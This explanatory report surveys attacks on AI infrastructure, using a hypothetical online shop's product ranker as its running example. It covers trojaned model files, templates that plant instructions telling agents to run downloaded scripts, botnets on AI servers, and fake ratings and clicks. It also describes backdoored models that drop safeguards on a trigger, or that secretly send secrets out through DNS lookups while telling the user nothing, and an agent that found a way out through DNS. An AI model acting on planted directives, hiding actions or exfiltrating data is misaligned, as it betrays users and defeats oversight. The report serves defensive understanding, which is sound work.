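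The dates matter to anyone checking old downloads. Going by the later dates, the models were available for two to four days with a hidden trojan and a clean template. If an engineer had tested one on 25 November and approved it by name, a server that downloaded it on the 27th would have received a different template. Pinning the approved version would have kept out the new template but not the trojan, which was already in the file.

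### Instructions aimed at an agent

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and promoted them to people interested in cyber security. These files had no trojan at the end, but if the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system directive. The directive told any AI agent that could use PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window.

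Here a software agent could take the step that Mir2k left to a person. The attack worked only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run commands. In an ordinary chat program, the model might write something strange but could not fetch the script. If the agent ran commands without asking, the user might notice nothing. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

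The trigger "What is" is unusually broad. If the shop had used this model in an agent with access to its server, a customer who asked "What is the quietest kettle?" would have activated the template.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the list

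An attacker may not need a special file format if enough people will run an ordinary script. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May 2026. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copying its model card almost word for word, and added a file called loader.py. On Windows, this script downloaded and started an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data.

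The malicious code ran when the user started loader.py or an accompanying file, start.bat, not when they downloaded the repository. Running the script would have looked to a user like a normal part of setting up a model.

People found the repository easily because it was first on Hugging Face's list of trending models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours.

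The attackers probably inflated these numbers. HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its report. A later version gives the count without that remark, but The Hacker News also reports the suspicion. Neither explains how the numbers could have been inflated, and the number of real people who ran the script is unknown. If the suspicion is right, the inflated numbers pushed the repository up a ranking, which then brought visitors to the malicious code.

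The Hacker News also reports that investigators found six more repositories with a similar loader. Several had names that suggested GGUF versions of popular models, but the danger again came from the Python script.

Attackers have also used the hub's pages without offering a working model. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face demonstration pages that led visitors through GitHub to fake game-cheat downloads. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the accounts behind them had exchanged about 340,000 GitHub stars to make their projects look popular. The last page visitors reached had instructions to copy a command and run it on their own computers, much as the Mir2k models did.

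## What do botnets do on servers that run AI?

A botnet operator can take over one of the shop's servers if it accepts requests from the internet and has a security flaw or lacks a password. No one at the shop has to install a package, open a model file or copy a command. Researchers documented several botnets on AI servers in 2025 and 2026. The operators used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, flood other computers with traffic and steal keys.

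### How a server joins a botnet

The process starts with a scan, in which a program tries the same port at a huge number of internet addresses and records which ones reply. A port is a number that separates one service on a server from another, and each service usually answers at a standard one. LiteLLM normally uses port 4000, and Ollama, which people use to run language models on their own hardware, uses port 11434. An operator can save time by using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.

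The attacker then has to make the server run a command. A programming flaw may allow this, for example when a function for testing a connection runs any command it receives. In other cases the software works as intended, but its owner has left it open to strangers.

The command is usually short. It downloads a larger program from another machine and starts it. That program contacts its command server for orders, and often adds itself to the system's scheduler so that it restarts if somebody stops it. Many bots then scan for other open servers to infect, so the operator can collect thousands of machines without looking at any of them individually.

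### PoeLLM and its poem

Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, a botnet that mines cryptocurrency. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, traced it back to April 2026. PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. Most victims appear to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others run Gotenberg, a PDF converter, or Gitea, a code-hosting tool.

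The researchers found the botnet by accident while investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway appliance for companies. An infected appliance contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning for other vulnerable devices.

From May, the operator scanned mostly for ports 3000 and 4000, the defaults for Gotenberg and LiteLLM. When a vulnerable server replied, another machine sent it a request that made it download a file. On LiteLLM servers, the attackers probably used a connection test that ran a supplied command without checking the user's role. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) adds that the attackers combined this with a second flaw to get in without logging in.

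PoeLLM is unrelated to the poisoned LiteLLM packages of March, and a server running a genuine release could still have the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* notes that LiteLLM released a fix in April. If the shop had updated its gateway promptly, it would probably have fixed the flaw before the broad scanning began.

Once installed, the program has to find its command server. It does so by downloading a poem called "On the Nature of Connection" from GitHub. An ordinary internet address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255. The program takes the words at four fixed places in the poem, w₁ to w₄, and looks each one up in a built-in dictionary f. The address is

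f(w₁).f(w₂).f(w₃).f(w₄).

In one version of the poem, the words "driver", "diode", "decryption" and "string" stood for 92, 119, 165 and 74. To move the botnet to a new command server, the operator edits those words, and the infected machines work out the new address from them. The operator has done this 11 times.

If a network company blocks one command server, the operator can therefore reconnect the bots within minutes. Visits to GitHub also look normal on a server that developers use. But the poem is public, so once the researchers extracted the dictionary from the program, they could also read each new address. When Lumen published its findings, three of the 12 command servers were still active.

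TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'* reports that the researchers call this method "adversarial poetry". The term usually refers to poems that trick a language model into breaking its rules. Tom's Hardware points out that PoeLLM doesn't do that. An ordinary program reads the poem, and the AI models on the infected server aren't involved.

PoeLLM runs two mining programs, which do repetitive calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for coins. It also gives the operator a remote shell on the infected machine. Some bots have recently started trying to log in to other servers by guessing passwords. The researchers consider this an early experiment.

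The figure of 3,400 covers the whole campaign. Ankura reports a peak of about 800 active servers in a day, and Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* puts the peak slightly above 800. About a quarter of the total were therefore active on the busiest days.

According to TechRadar, Lumen's researchers compared their total with roughly 2,500 victims of the LiteLLM package attack. If that number comes from Hudson Rock's count of corporate domains, they were comparing servers with organisations.

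### Ray, NadMesh and Langflow

Ray is a framework that divides large computing jobs among a cluster of machines. Anyone who can reach its job interface can submit a program, and by default Ray runs it without requiring a password. Ray's maintainers consider this a design feature because they tell users to keep Ray on a closed network. There is no patch, so owners have to restrict access themselves.

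*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. The program took about 60 per cent of the processors, which left the owner's work running and made the theft harder to notice. It also shut down rival attackers' cryptocurrency miners.

Infected machines checked a GitLab page every 15 minutes for new versions of the program. GitLab removed the page on 5 November 2025, and five days later the attackers were using GitHub. When GitHub closed their account on 17 November, the attackers opened another within two hours. Besides mining, they stole database passwords and used some clusters to overload other servers with connections.

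Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, but they do not give a total for infections. They say only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised. Some of the exposed servers were decoys that researchers had set up to attract and record attacks. One compromised cluster contained more than a thousand machines.

NadMesh, which appeared in July 2026, targets AI services more deliberately. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, the operator uses Shodan to collect the addresses of Ollama servers, image generators and tools for building AI applications. These addresses enter the scanning queue at priority 20, compared with 5 for randomly chosen networks. Only servers that earlier scans marked as vulnerable can rank higher, at 50.

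After breaking into a server, the NadMesh program reports the cloud keys, passwords and names of AI models it finds. It also lists any tools offered through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools) that would let an attacker run commands. It sets up three separate ways to restart itself, so it will soon return if an engineer removes only one of them.

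Most of the attacks XLab observed went through ordinary software. The Hacker News reports that 30 per cent targeted Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and 22 per cent targeted Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds. Attempts to run commands through MCP made up 0.78 per cent.

NadMesh's own control panel is a poor guide to its size because its figures contradict each other. On 10 July it showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours, and it listed 16 active bots in one box and 12 in another. The panel's count of 3,811 unique Amazon cloud keys also comes from the operator. In early July, XLab's sensors independently recorded about 139 different addresses a day sending out NadMesh, but this isn't a count of the bots either.

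The simplest of these botnets entered servers through Langflow, a visual tool for building applications around language models. Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, describes attacks on a function that is supposed to check code but also runs it. The attackers used it to install a version of Gafgyt, a long-established family of bots. This version can only flood a target with traffic to make it unreachable. It has no miner, and because it also has no scanner, the operator has to find new victims by other means. It cannot restart itself after the server reboots.

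| Botnet | Entry | Purpose | Measured size | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM (from April 2026) | Flaws in LiteLLM and other exposed services | Mining and finding new victims | More than 3,400 servers in total, about 800 on peak days | Black Lotus Labs |
| ShadowRay 2.0 (November 2025) | Ray's job interface, open without a password | Mining, theft of passwords and flooding | No infected total; more than 230,000 servers exposed | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
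| NadMesh (July 2026) | Exposed Docker, Jenkins and other services; weak passwords | Theft of cloud keys and access to AI services | About 139 source addresses a day | QiAnXin XLab |
| Gafgyt through Langflow (July 2026) | A flaw in Langflow's code check | Flooding | No figure published | Nobody, in published reports |

These figures count different things, so they can't show which botnet was the largest.

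### Ransomware for model files

Attackers have also begun to target the model files on AI servers. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig found ENCFORGE, ransomware that encrypts files so its operator can demand payment for the key. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) links it to an attacker who uses an AI agent to break into servers. The agent got in through the same Langflow flaw as the Gafgyt attackers, then escaped Langflow's container and gained control of the whole server.

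ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including safetensors and GGUF model files, FAISS files (which hold vector indexes), training data and some ordinary documents. Clark's best evidence of deliberate targeting is the program's help text, which gives LoRA files as an example of what an operator might add to the list. Someone writing ransomware for ordinary offices would have little reason to think of LoRA files.

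The program encrypts only parts of each file, which is faster than encrypting all of it and still leaves the file unusable. It locks the encryption key with a second key, which only the attacker can unlock. It cannot send files elsewhere, so the attacker's only leverage is the owner's need to recover them.

The damage to the shop would depend on which files it could replace. Its engineers could download the original embedding and ranking models again, but without a backup they would have to repeat the fine-tuning. They could rebuild the vector index from the catalogue, unless ENCFORGE had encrypted the catalogue too. Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model for a large company costs $75,000 to $500,000, including several training runs and the engineers' time. A small shop's ranker might cost much less.

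The evidence comes from one observed session. The Hacker News notes that Sysdig gave no victim count and did not publish how many files ENCFORGE encrypted. Somebody clearly built a tool to destroy these files and tried to use it, but the evidence does not show that such attacks are common.

### Has a botnet changed a ranking?

There appears to be no published case of botnet code altering a working ranker or knowledge graph, or being found inside one.

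Several attackers came close to AI ranking and knowledge systems but used their access for something else. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a hijacked LiteLLM gateway with access to Amazon's hosted AI models. The intruder used it to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on another LiteLLM gateway, where the intruder stole secrets, collected data from its database and installed a miner. Microsoft also reports an intrusion on RAGFlow, a retrieval system that supplies documents to language models. That intrusion began with what may have been a search for other services on the internal network.

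The known attack that came closest to putting botnet code into a model targeted a decoy Ollama server. According to Akamai's *Decentralized Threat*, the attackers tried to create a new model with a template that would run a command. In other requests during the same attack, they tried to install a miner, so the template was probably another way to start it. Nothing suggests that they wanted to change a model's answers.

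An intruder on the gateway would need the same access as the poisoned LiteLLM package to move one kettle up the shop's results. They would need either a password that allows changes to the product data or knowledge graph, or a way to run code on a machine that computes or handles the scores. They could also replace the ranker's weights if they could write to the folder that holds them, but the new weights would take effect only when the ranker reloaded.

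They would also need to learn how the shop's database identifies its products and find a change that raises the right kettle in the rankings without spoiling the other results. They might have to repeat the work whenever the engineers rebuilt the index or retrained the ranker.

Some intruders probably had enough access to try altering model weights. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model files on some of the compromised Ray servers, and on one server, the attackers obtained a database password that gave them full administrative rights. ENCFORGE needs permission to overwrite weights to encrypt them, and the same permission would let an attacker replace them with altered ones.

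Money is a better explanation, because a miner works much the same way on every server and the operator gets paid without knowing what the victim's business is. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe one hijacked cluster that would cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Mining on it might earn far less, but the attackers don't pay the bill, so almost everything they earn is profit.

Changing how an AI system ranks kettles, for example, earns a botnet operator money only if someone sells more kettles as a result. The operator would need to own a kettle business or find a seller willing to pay, and that seller can buy fake clicks and reviews without breaking into a server.

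This makes attacks on rankings less likely, but the lack of reports is weak evidence that none have happened. Miners are much easier to notice than altered rankings because they slow machines down and contact known mining services. Black Lotus Labs can detect that contact in network traffic, but not a change in a shop's rankings, such as a kettle moving from third place to first. The shop's staff might notice the change but put it down to a price cut or new reviews.

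Decoy servers have a similar limit. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90 days of attacks on decoys set up by the security company Wiz, which recorded credential theft, mining and attempts to influence language models with planted instructions. But a decoy has no real customers, so nobody could make money by changing the order of its search results.

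Suppose twenty attacks on rankings had taken place, each with an independent chance d of being discovered and publicly reported. The chance of hearing about none of them would be (1 − d)²⁰, which is about 67 per cent if d is 2 per cent and about one in a million if d is 50 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of d, but it is probably much lower for a small change in a ranking than for a miner that takes over half the processors.

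Researchers can learn more by reading the bots' code. The Gafgyt bot that Cashdollar analysed could only flood targets, so it could not have changed a ranking. PoeLLM and the program used on Ray servers both gave their operators a remote shell. Commands typed into a remote shell don't appear in the bot's code, so reading the code can't show everything the operators did.

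## Can a neural network itself hide malicious behaviour?

Researchers can read a bot's code to find out what it can do, but they can learn almost nothing about how a neural network will respond to a particular input from reading its weights, the numbers that determine its output. An attacker can store a program in the weights, or make the network learn a harmful rule that it applies whenever somebody uses it.

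### Programs stored in weights

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) measured how much malware a network can hold. Each weight in their models took up four bytes. The first byte largely determines the size of the number, and the other three add precision. The researchers kept the first byte in a normal range and replaced the other three with pieces of malware.

The researchers hid malware in the weights of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Each neuron (a unit that combines the outputs of the layer before it) in the layer they chose has 4,096 incoming weights. Each weight can hold three bytes of malware, so each neuron can hold 12 kilobytes. They overwrote 3,150 neurons, about three quarters of the layer, and retrained the rest of the network. This fitted 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte model and reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They submitted some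 of the altered models to 58 antivirus programs, and none flagged them.

Smaller networks have less room for hidden data. Putting 7.1 megabytes of malware into MobileNet, a 13.55-megabyte network, cut its accuracy from 71.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Attackers can also hide data without finding unimportant neurons. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes a simpler experiment that overwrote the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers and stored large amounts of data in every model tested. Networks have this spare room because they usually store their weights more precisely than necessary.

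EvilModel needs a second program, which Wang and colleagues call the receiver. It must already be on the victim's machine to read the right weights, reassemble the malware and run it. The method therefore helps an attacker smuggle more malware onto a machine that already runs their code, but it doesn't give them initial access. In the Mir2k attack, the PowerShell command served as the receiver, although the trojan was at the end of the file and not in the weights.

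Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the bytes that store its weights, which usually breaks any malware hidden in them. If the shop had downloaded a ranker with malware in its weights, training it further on sales data would probably have destroyed the malware. A learned rule withstands these changes better because it doesn't depend on the exact value of every byte.

### How a network learns a backdoor

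During training, a program gives the network an example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the network produces the desired outputs for most examples.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks. If an input x has no trigger, the model gives the correct output y. If an input x* contains the trigger, the model gives y*, the output the attacker wants. Training can teach both tasks by minimising

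L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_trigger(θ),

where θ stands for the weights. The first term measures errors on ordinary inputs, so keeping it low preserves the model's normal performance. The second measures how far the model is from the attacker's output when the trigger is present, and λ sets how much this counts.

*RAGLeak* (2026) omits λ and adds the losses over all benign and poisoned examples, so the balance depends on how many there are of each. The trained language model answers normally from retrieved documents until the trigger appears, then writes out the retrieved text in encoded form.

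In the shop, suppose a clean ranker gives three kettles the scores 2.1, 1.8 and 0.4. An attacker wants the third kettle to win whenever its product description contains a certain phrase. If r(x) is the clean score and t(x) is 1 when the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, a backdoored ranker might behave like

s(x) = r(x) + 3.0 t(x).

| Kettle | Clean score | Score when the third description has the trigger |
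|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The 3.0 bonus moves Kettle C from last place to first, though any bonus above 1.7 would have been enough. A trained network doesn't contain a separate instruction to add 3.0, because training spreads the effect over many weights.

A trigger changes the ranking only if it affects some products' scores differently from others. If the phrase were in the customer's query and added 3.0 to every product's score, the scores would be 5.1, 4.8 and 3.4, and the order would stay the same. For a trigger in the query to work, the rule must also depend on the product, for example by adding the bonus to only one brand.

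The shop's engineers might test the ranker on 1,000 past searches. If none of them includes a product with the trigger phrase, t(x) is always 0 and every score equals the clean score, so no measure of ranking quality can reveal the backdoor. If one search in 10,000 includes the trigger, the chance that the test contains at least one such search is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Even if it does, one bad result among 1,000 would hardly change the average.

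Real backdoors can change a network's normal performance slightly, but often too little to arouse suspicion. Finding a backdoor therefore usually takes methods other than an ordinary accuracy test.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data doesn't need access to the training program. The program computes the loss over all the training data, so the poisoned examples supply the second term of the equation.

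Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of its training data. For a large language model, even 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

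The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

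The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

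The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

The team found a similar pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models. In one fine-tuning experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or had a similar phrase in its place.

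Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. They also tried only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. One of the behaviours was producing gibberish, which they chose partly because they could measure it during training. The experiment began with the poisoned documents already in the dataset, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to get them past a company's data filters.

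The figure of 250 is therefore not a threshold for every AI system. The shop's ranker learns from product data and clicks, and the experiment didn't include a ranker. But the fine-tuning results suggest that the shop shouldn't rely on a large amount of genuine sales data to offset a few hundred poisoned examples.

### Tampered weights

An attacker can also download a good model, train it on poisoned examples and upload the result under a new name. This gives them more control, because they choose all the training data and can test the backdoor before anyone else downloads the model.

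*DisarmRAG* (2025) applies this approach to retrieval. Developers often choose embedding models from public leaderboards, so an attacker could promote a tampered model there. But simply fine-tuning a retriever for the attack can shift the embeddings of all texts and make normal searches worse, which might cause the model to fail the shop's ordinary tests.

Safetensors doesn't help here, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, also points out.

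### An altered computation graph

A backdoor can also get into a finished model without any training. Some formats, including ONNX, store the network's weights along with its computational graph, which lists the operations that turn an input into an output and the connections between them. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) introduced a technique called ShadowLogic that adds operations to this graph.

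In one of HiddenLayer's demonstrations, the added operations produced 1 if a picture contained bright red pixels and 0 if it didn't. The graph multiplied this number by a constant and added the result to the outputs of ResNet, an image classifier. The model classified a picture of a German shepherd correctly, but when the researchers put a red square on the picture, the model classified it as a "tench", a fish. The backdoor works much like the +3.0 in the kettle example, except that here the extra calculation is a separate part of the model.

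The trigger can be an ordinary part of the input rather than something an attacker adds. Another version of the backdoor changed the model's answer to "Pomeranian" whenever the model recognised a German shepherd in a picture. HiddenLayer also altered Phi-3, a small language model, so that a trigger word made it write a preset sentence.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used the technique to disable the safeguards of two language models when a trigger phrase appeared. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from zero to 62 per cent for Phi-3 and 70 per cent for Llama 3.2. Responses took about 1.2 per cent longer, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

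The original weights stay the same, so a check that covers only the weights misses the change. A hash of the whole file would reveal it, but only if an engineer has a trustworthy hash of the original to compare. HiddenLayer says these backdoors survive fine-tuning, but Schulz and colleagues did not test this in language models.

ShadowLogic would be a risk to the shop if its engineers downloaded an ONNX version of their ranker, perhaps because it ran faster. A safetensors file has no graph to alter because separate code defines the model's operations.

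The operations in these demonstrations only calculate and compare values inside the model. They can't steal a password the way a malicious pickle file can, but they can change text that another program acts on. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor in Phi-4 that interferes with web addresses as the model writes requests to outside tools.

### A changed loss function

*Blind Backdoors* describes an attack that uses malicious code to train hidden behaviour into a model. The attacker changes the function that computes the loss in a shared library that developers use to train their models. Anyone who trains a model with that version of the library may get a backdoor, even if their data and the downloaded model they start from are clean.

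Training normally goes through the data in small batches. For each batch, the altered function computes the ordinary loss. It also copies some inputs, adds the trigger to the copies, replaces their correct labels with the attacker's and computes a second loss on them. It then returns both losses combined into one number. The rest of the training program is unchanged and adjusts the weights to reduce that number. The poisoned examples exist only in memory, so someone who inspects the dataset afterwards won't find them.

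Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. This makes it hard to choose λ, which sets how much the attacker's task counts in training, because the right balance depends on the model and the data. If the task counts too little, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it counts too much, normal performance suffers.

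Their solution is to let the code find the balance during training. For each task it computes a gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights increases the loss fastest. If g₀ is the gradient for the normal task and g₁ the one for the backdoor, the code picks two coefficients, α₀ and α₁, that minimise

‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖².

The two coefficients can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the network has only two weights, with g₀ = (4, 0) and g₁ = (0, 1). The combined gradient is shortest when α₀ = 1/17 and α₁ = 16/17, so the task with the larger gradient gets the smaller coefficient. The combined gradient is then (4/17, 16/17), and a small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses by about the same amount.

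The researchers tested the method on several tasks. The last two columns compare a clean model with a backdoored one, first on normal inputs and then on the attacker's task with the trigger present.

| Normal task | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Normal accuracy | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | The answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
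| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | The answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | The answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read a two-digit number | Pixel pattern | The product of the two digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | The identity of four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | A positive verdict | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

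The face-counting result shows that a backdoor can do more than force one wrong answer. The trigger switched a model from counting the people in a photograph to identifying them. This backdoor worked less often than the others, but the model still identified people correctly far more often than the clean model did.

The film-review experiment is closest to what an attacker might want in the shop. The attacker doesn't have to add anything to a review, because any mention of Ed Wood activates the backdoor. Even a review saying that Wood could have made a better film would be classified as positive. If a ranker learned a similar rule about a brand name, ordinary product descriptions that mention the brand would trigger it, and neither the customer nor the seller would need to know about it.

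*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, says code poisoning has the widest range of victims of any kind of backdoor attack, because it reaches everyone who uses the altered code. The LiteLLM attack shows that malicious code can reach thousands of machines through a library, but that code isn't known to have changed how any model learned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their method in their own copy of the Transformers library and didn't release it to unsuspecting users.

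The attack's source code is readable, so a careful reviewer could find it. Automated tests were less likely to catch it, because in the three popular training libraries the two researchers looked at, the tests checked the dimensions of the loss but not whether its value was correct. The attack's extra calculations also take time and memory, but users may not notice because they often don't know how much a normal training run should need.

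### Model-as-a-Trojan

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent's language model than in an image classifier, where it can only produce a wrong answer, because the agent's software carries out commands that the model writes. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrated this with a tampered version of Qwen3-8B. The two JFrog researchers trained a LoRA add-on containing the backdoor in about three hours on one Apple computer.

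The trigger was access to a shell, a tool for running commands. At the start of a conversation, the model issued a command to read a fake secret that the researchers had placed in the test environment and send it to a server they controlled. It then answered the user's question without mentioning the command. In an ordinary chat without tools, the model only answered the question, so testing it that way would not have revealed the malicious behaviour.

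Haryati and Zychlinski ran the tampered model in isolated containers, with five formats for requesting tools and nine setups for each. Some setups had no network, no secret or no shell. In all 45 combinations the model behaved as they had trained it to, including staying silent when it had no shell. The original Qwen model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison runs. When told not to run commands, the tampered model ignored the instruction in all 20 trials.

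The attack depended on three things outside the model. The agent's software had to run the command without asking anyone, the command had to be able to read the secret, and the container had to be able to look up internet names through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. The command hid the secret in these lookups. A firewall that blocked all other outside traffic didn't stop the leak in five of six formats. When the researchers allowed lookups only for approved names, the secret didn't get out.

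The researchers describe the weights as malware, but the agent's software ran the command. In the shop, an agent that maintains the catalogue and has shell access might carry out this attack. A language model that only writes answers for customers couldn't, and neither could a ranker that only returns scores.

These were laboratory tests of one model at one size, in one agent program, with six opening messages and a fake secret. They show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work elsewhere. Haryati and Zychlinski also mention an OpenAI research agent that found a way out through DNS in 2026 without any malicious training. Suspicious DNS lookups by an agent therefore don't prove that somebody planted a backdoor in its model.

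Other triggers can be harder to include in a test. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a separate experiment from 2026 in which an agent behaves normally until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. The agent then sends out credentials along with its normal requests. An engineer who tested the model before that year, with the computer's date set correctly, would see only normal behaviour, however many questions they asked.

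### Backdoors in retrieval models and rankers

The best recent evidence about search systems concerns retrievers. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests backdoored retrievers in agentic search, where a language model can search several times before it answers. It scores the answers with F1, which combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

Backdoor training changed F1 by at most 1.92 points on questions without the trigger, and sometimes raised it. Adding the trigger reduced F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The unchanged language model gave worse answers because the retriever gave it worse material.

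One trigger was the ordinary word "author". F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones on 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word, such as questions about who wrote a book. A common trigger lets a backdoor affect many people without further action by the attacker. It also makes discovery more likely, because users may notice that a whole type of question gets bad answers.

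A backdoored retriever can also return specific content that an attacker wants. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) considers systems that look up code examples before a language model writes a program. The attacker publishes a poisoned retriever that selects unsafe code for certain queries and works normally for others. The attacker must also add a few unsafe examples to the database, because the retriever can only return what is there. In the shop, adding the content would be easy for a seller, whose product pages go into the index anyway.

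Comparable experiments on rankers are much harder to find. The same training method should work, since a ranker also learns by reducing a loss. But the success rates from image classifiers or retrievers may not apply, because a ranker's score for one product matters only in relation to the others. A bonus of 3.0 puts kettle C first among these three, but it wouldn't be enough against a kettle that scores 3.5.

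## How can bots and planted text change a ranking from outside, and how is that noticed?

A seller can raise a kettle's ranking in an online shop without touching the shop's code or models. The ranking system uses ratings, clicks, reviews and product pages from people outside the company as evidence of what customers want, so false evidence changes the ranking even when every program works as its engineers intended.

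### Ratings, clicks and links

Suppose a kettle has 20 honest ratings that average 3.0 stars, or 60 stars in all. Its seller pays for 30 five-star ratings, which add another 150. The average is now

(60 + 150) / (20 + 30) = 4.2.

If the shop sorts by average rating, the kettle now ranks above every rival rated 4.1. The number of fake ratings needed depends on how many honest ones there are. A kettle with 2,000 honest ratings averaging 3.0 would need 3,000 fake fives to reach 4.2, so new and rarely bought products are the easiest to push up the ranking.

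Using the median (the middle rating) wouldn't help here, because 30 of the 50 ratings are fives, which makes the median five too. The shop could count only ratings from people who bought the kettle. This would make each fake rating more expensive, but only by the shop's commission and the postage, because a seller who buys their own kettle gets the rest of the money back.

Clicks are cheaper to fake because a program can produce them without buying anything. A ranker trained on the shop's logs commonly learns to treat a product that people clicked as better than one they saw and skipped. If a bot's clicks lift a kettle from tenth place to third, more people see it and click on it, and those honest clicks may keep it there after the bot stops. The fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, with its probably inflated download count, attracted real visitors in much the same way.

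Web search engines also use links between sites as a sign of quality. Google's spam policies forbid buying links to gain rank and using programs to create links automatically. They also cover hacked sites, where an intruder adds hidden links or text to somebody else's pages. The break-in happens at the site, but the planted content is data poisoning for the search engine.

### Fake customers in a recommender

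Many shops recommend products through collaborative filtering, which predicts what a customer will like from what similar customers bought. A simple version represents each customer as a list with a 1 for every product they have bought and a 0 for every other product. The cosine similarity of two customers' lists is the number of products both bought, divided by √(a × b), where a and b are the numbers of products each customer bought.

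Suppose a customer has bought a pan, a set of scales and a whisk. The most similar honest customer has bought the pan, the scales, a toaster and kettle A. They have two products in common, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 4), or about 0.58. An attacker creates an account that has bought the pan, the scales, the whisk and kettle C. Its similarity to the customer is 3/√(3 × 4), or about 0.87, so the system recommends kettle C first. If the system uses the ten most similar customers, ten such accounts can fill all ten places.

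The attacker usually doesn't know what a particular customer has bought but can copy popular combinations. Ten extra sales would hardly change kettle C's position on a bestseller list, so staff who watch only that list could miss the attack.

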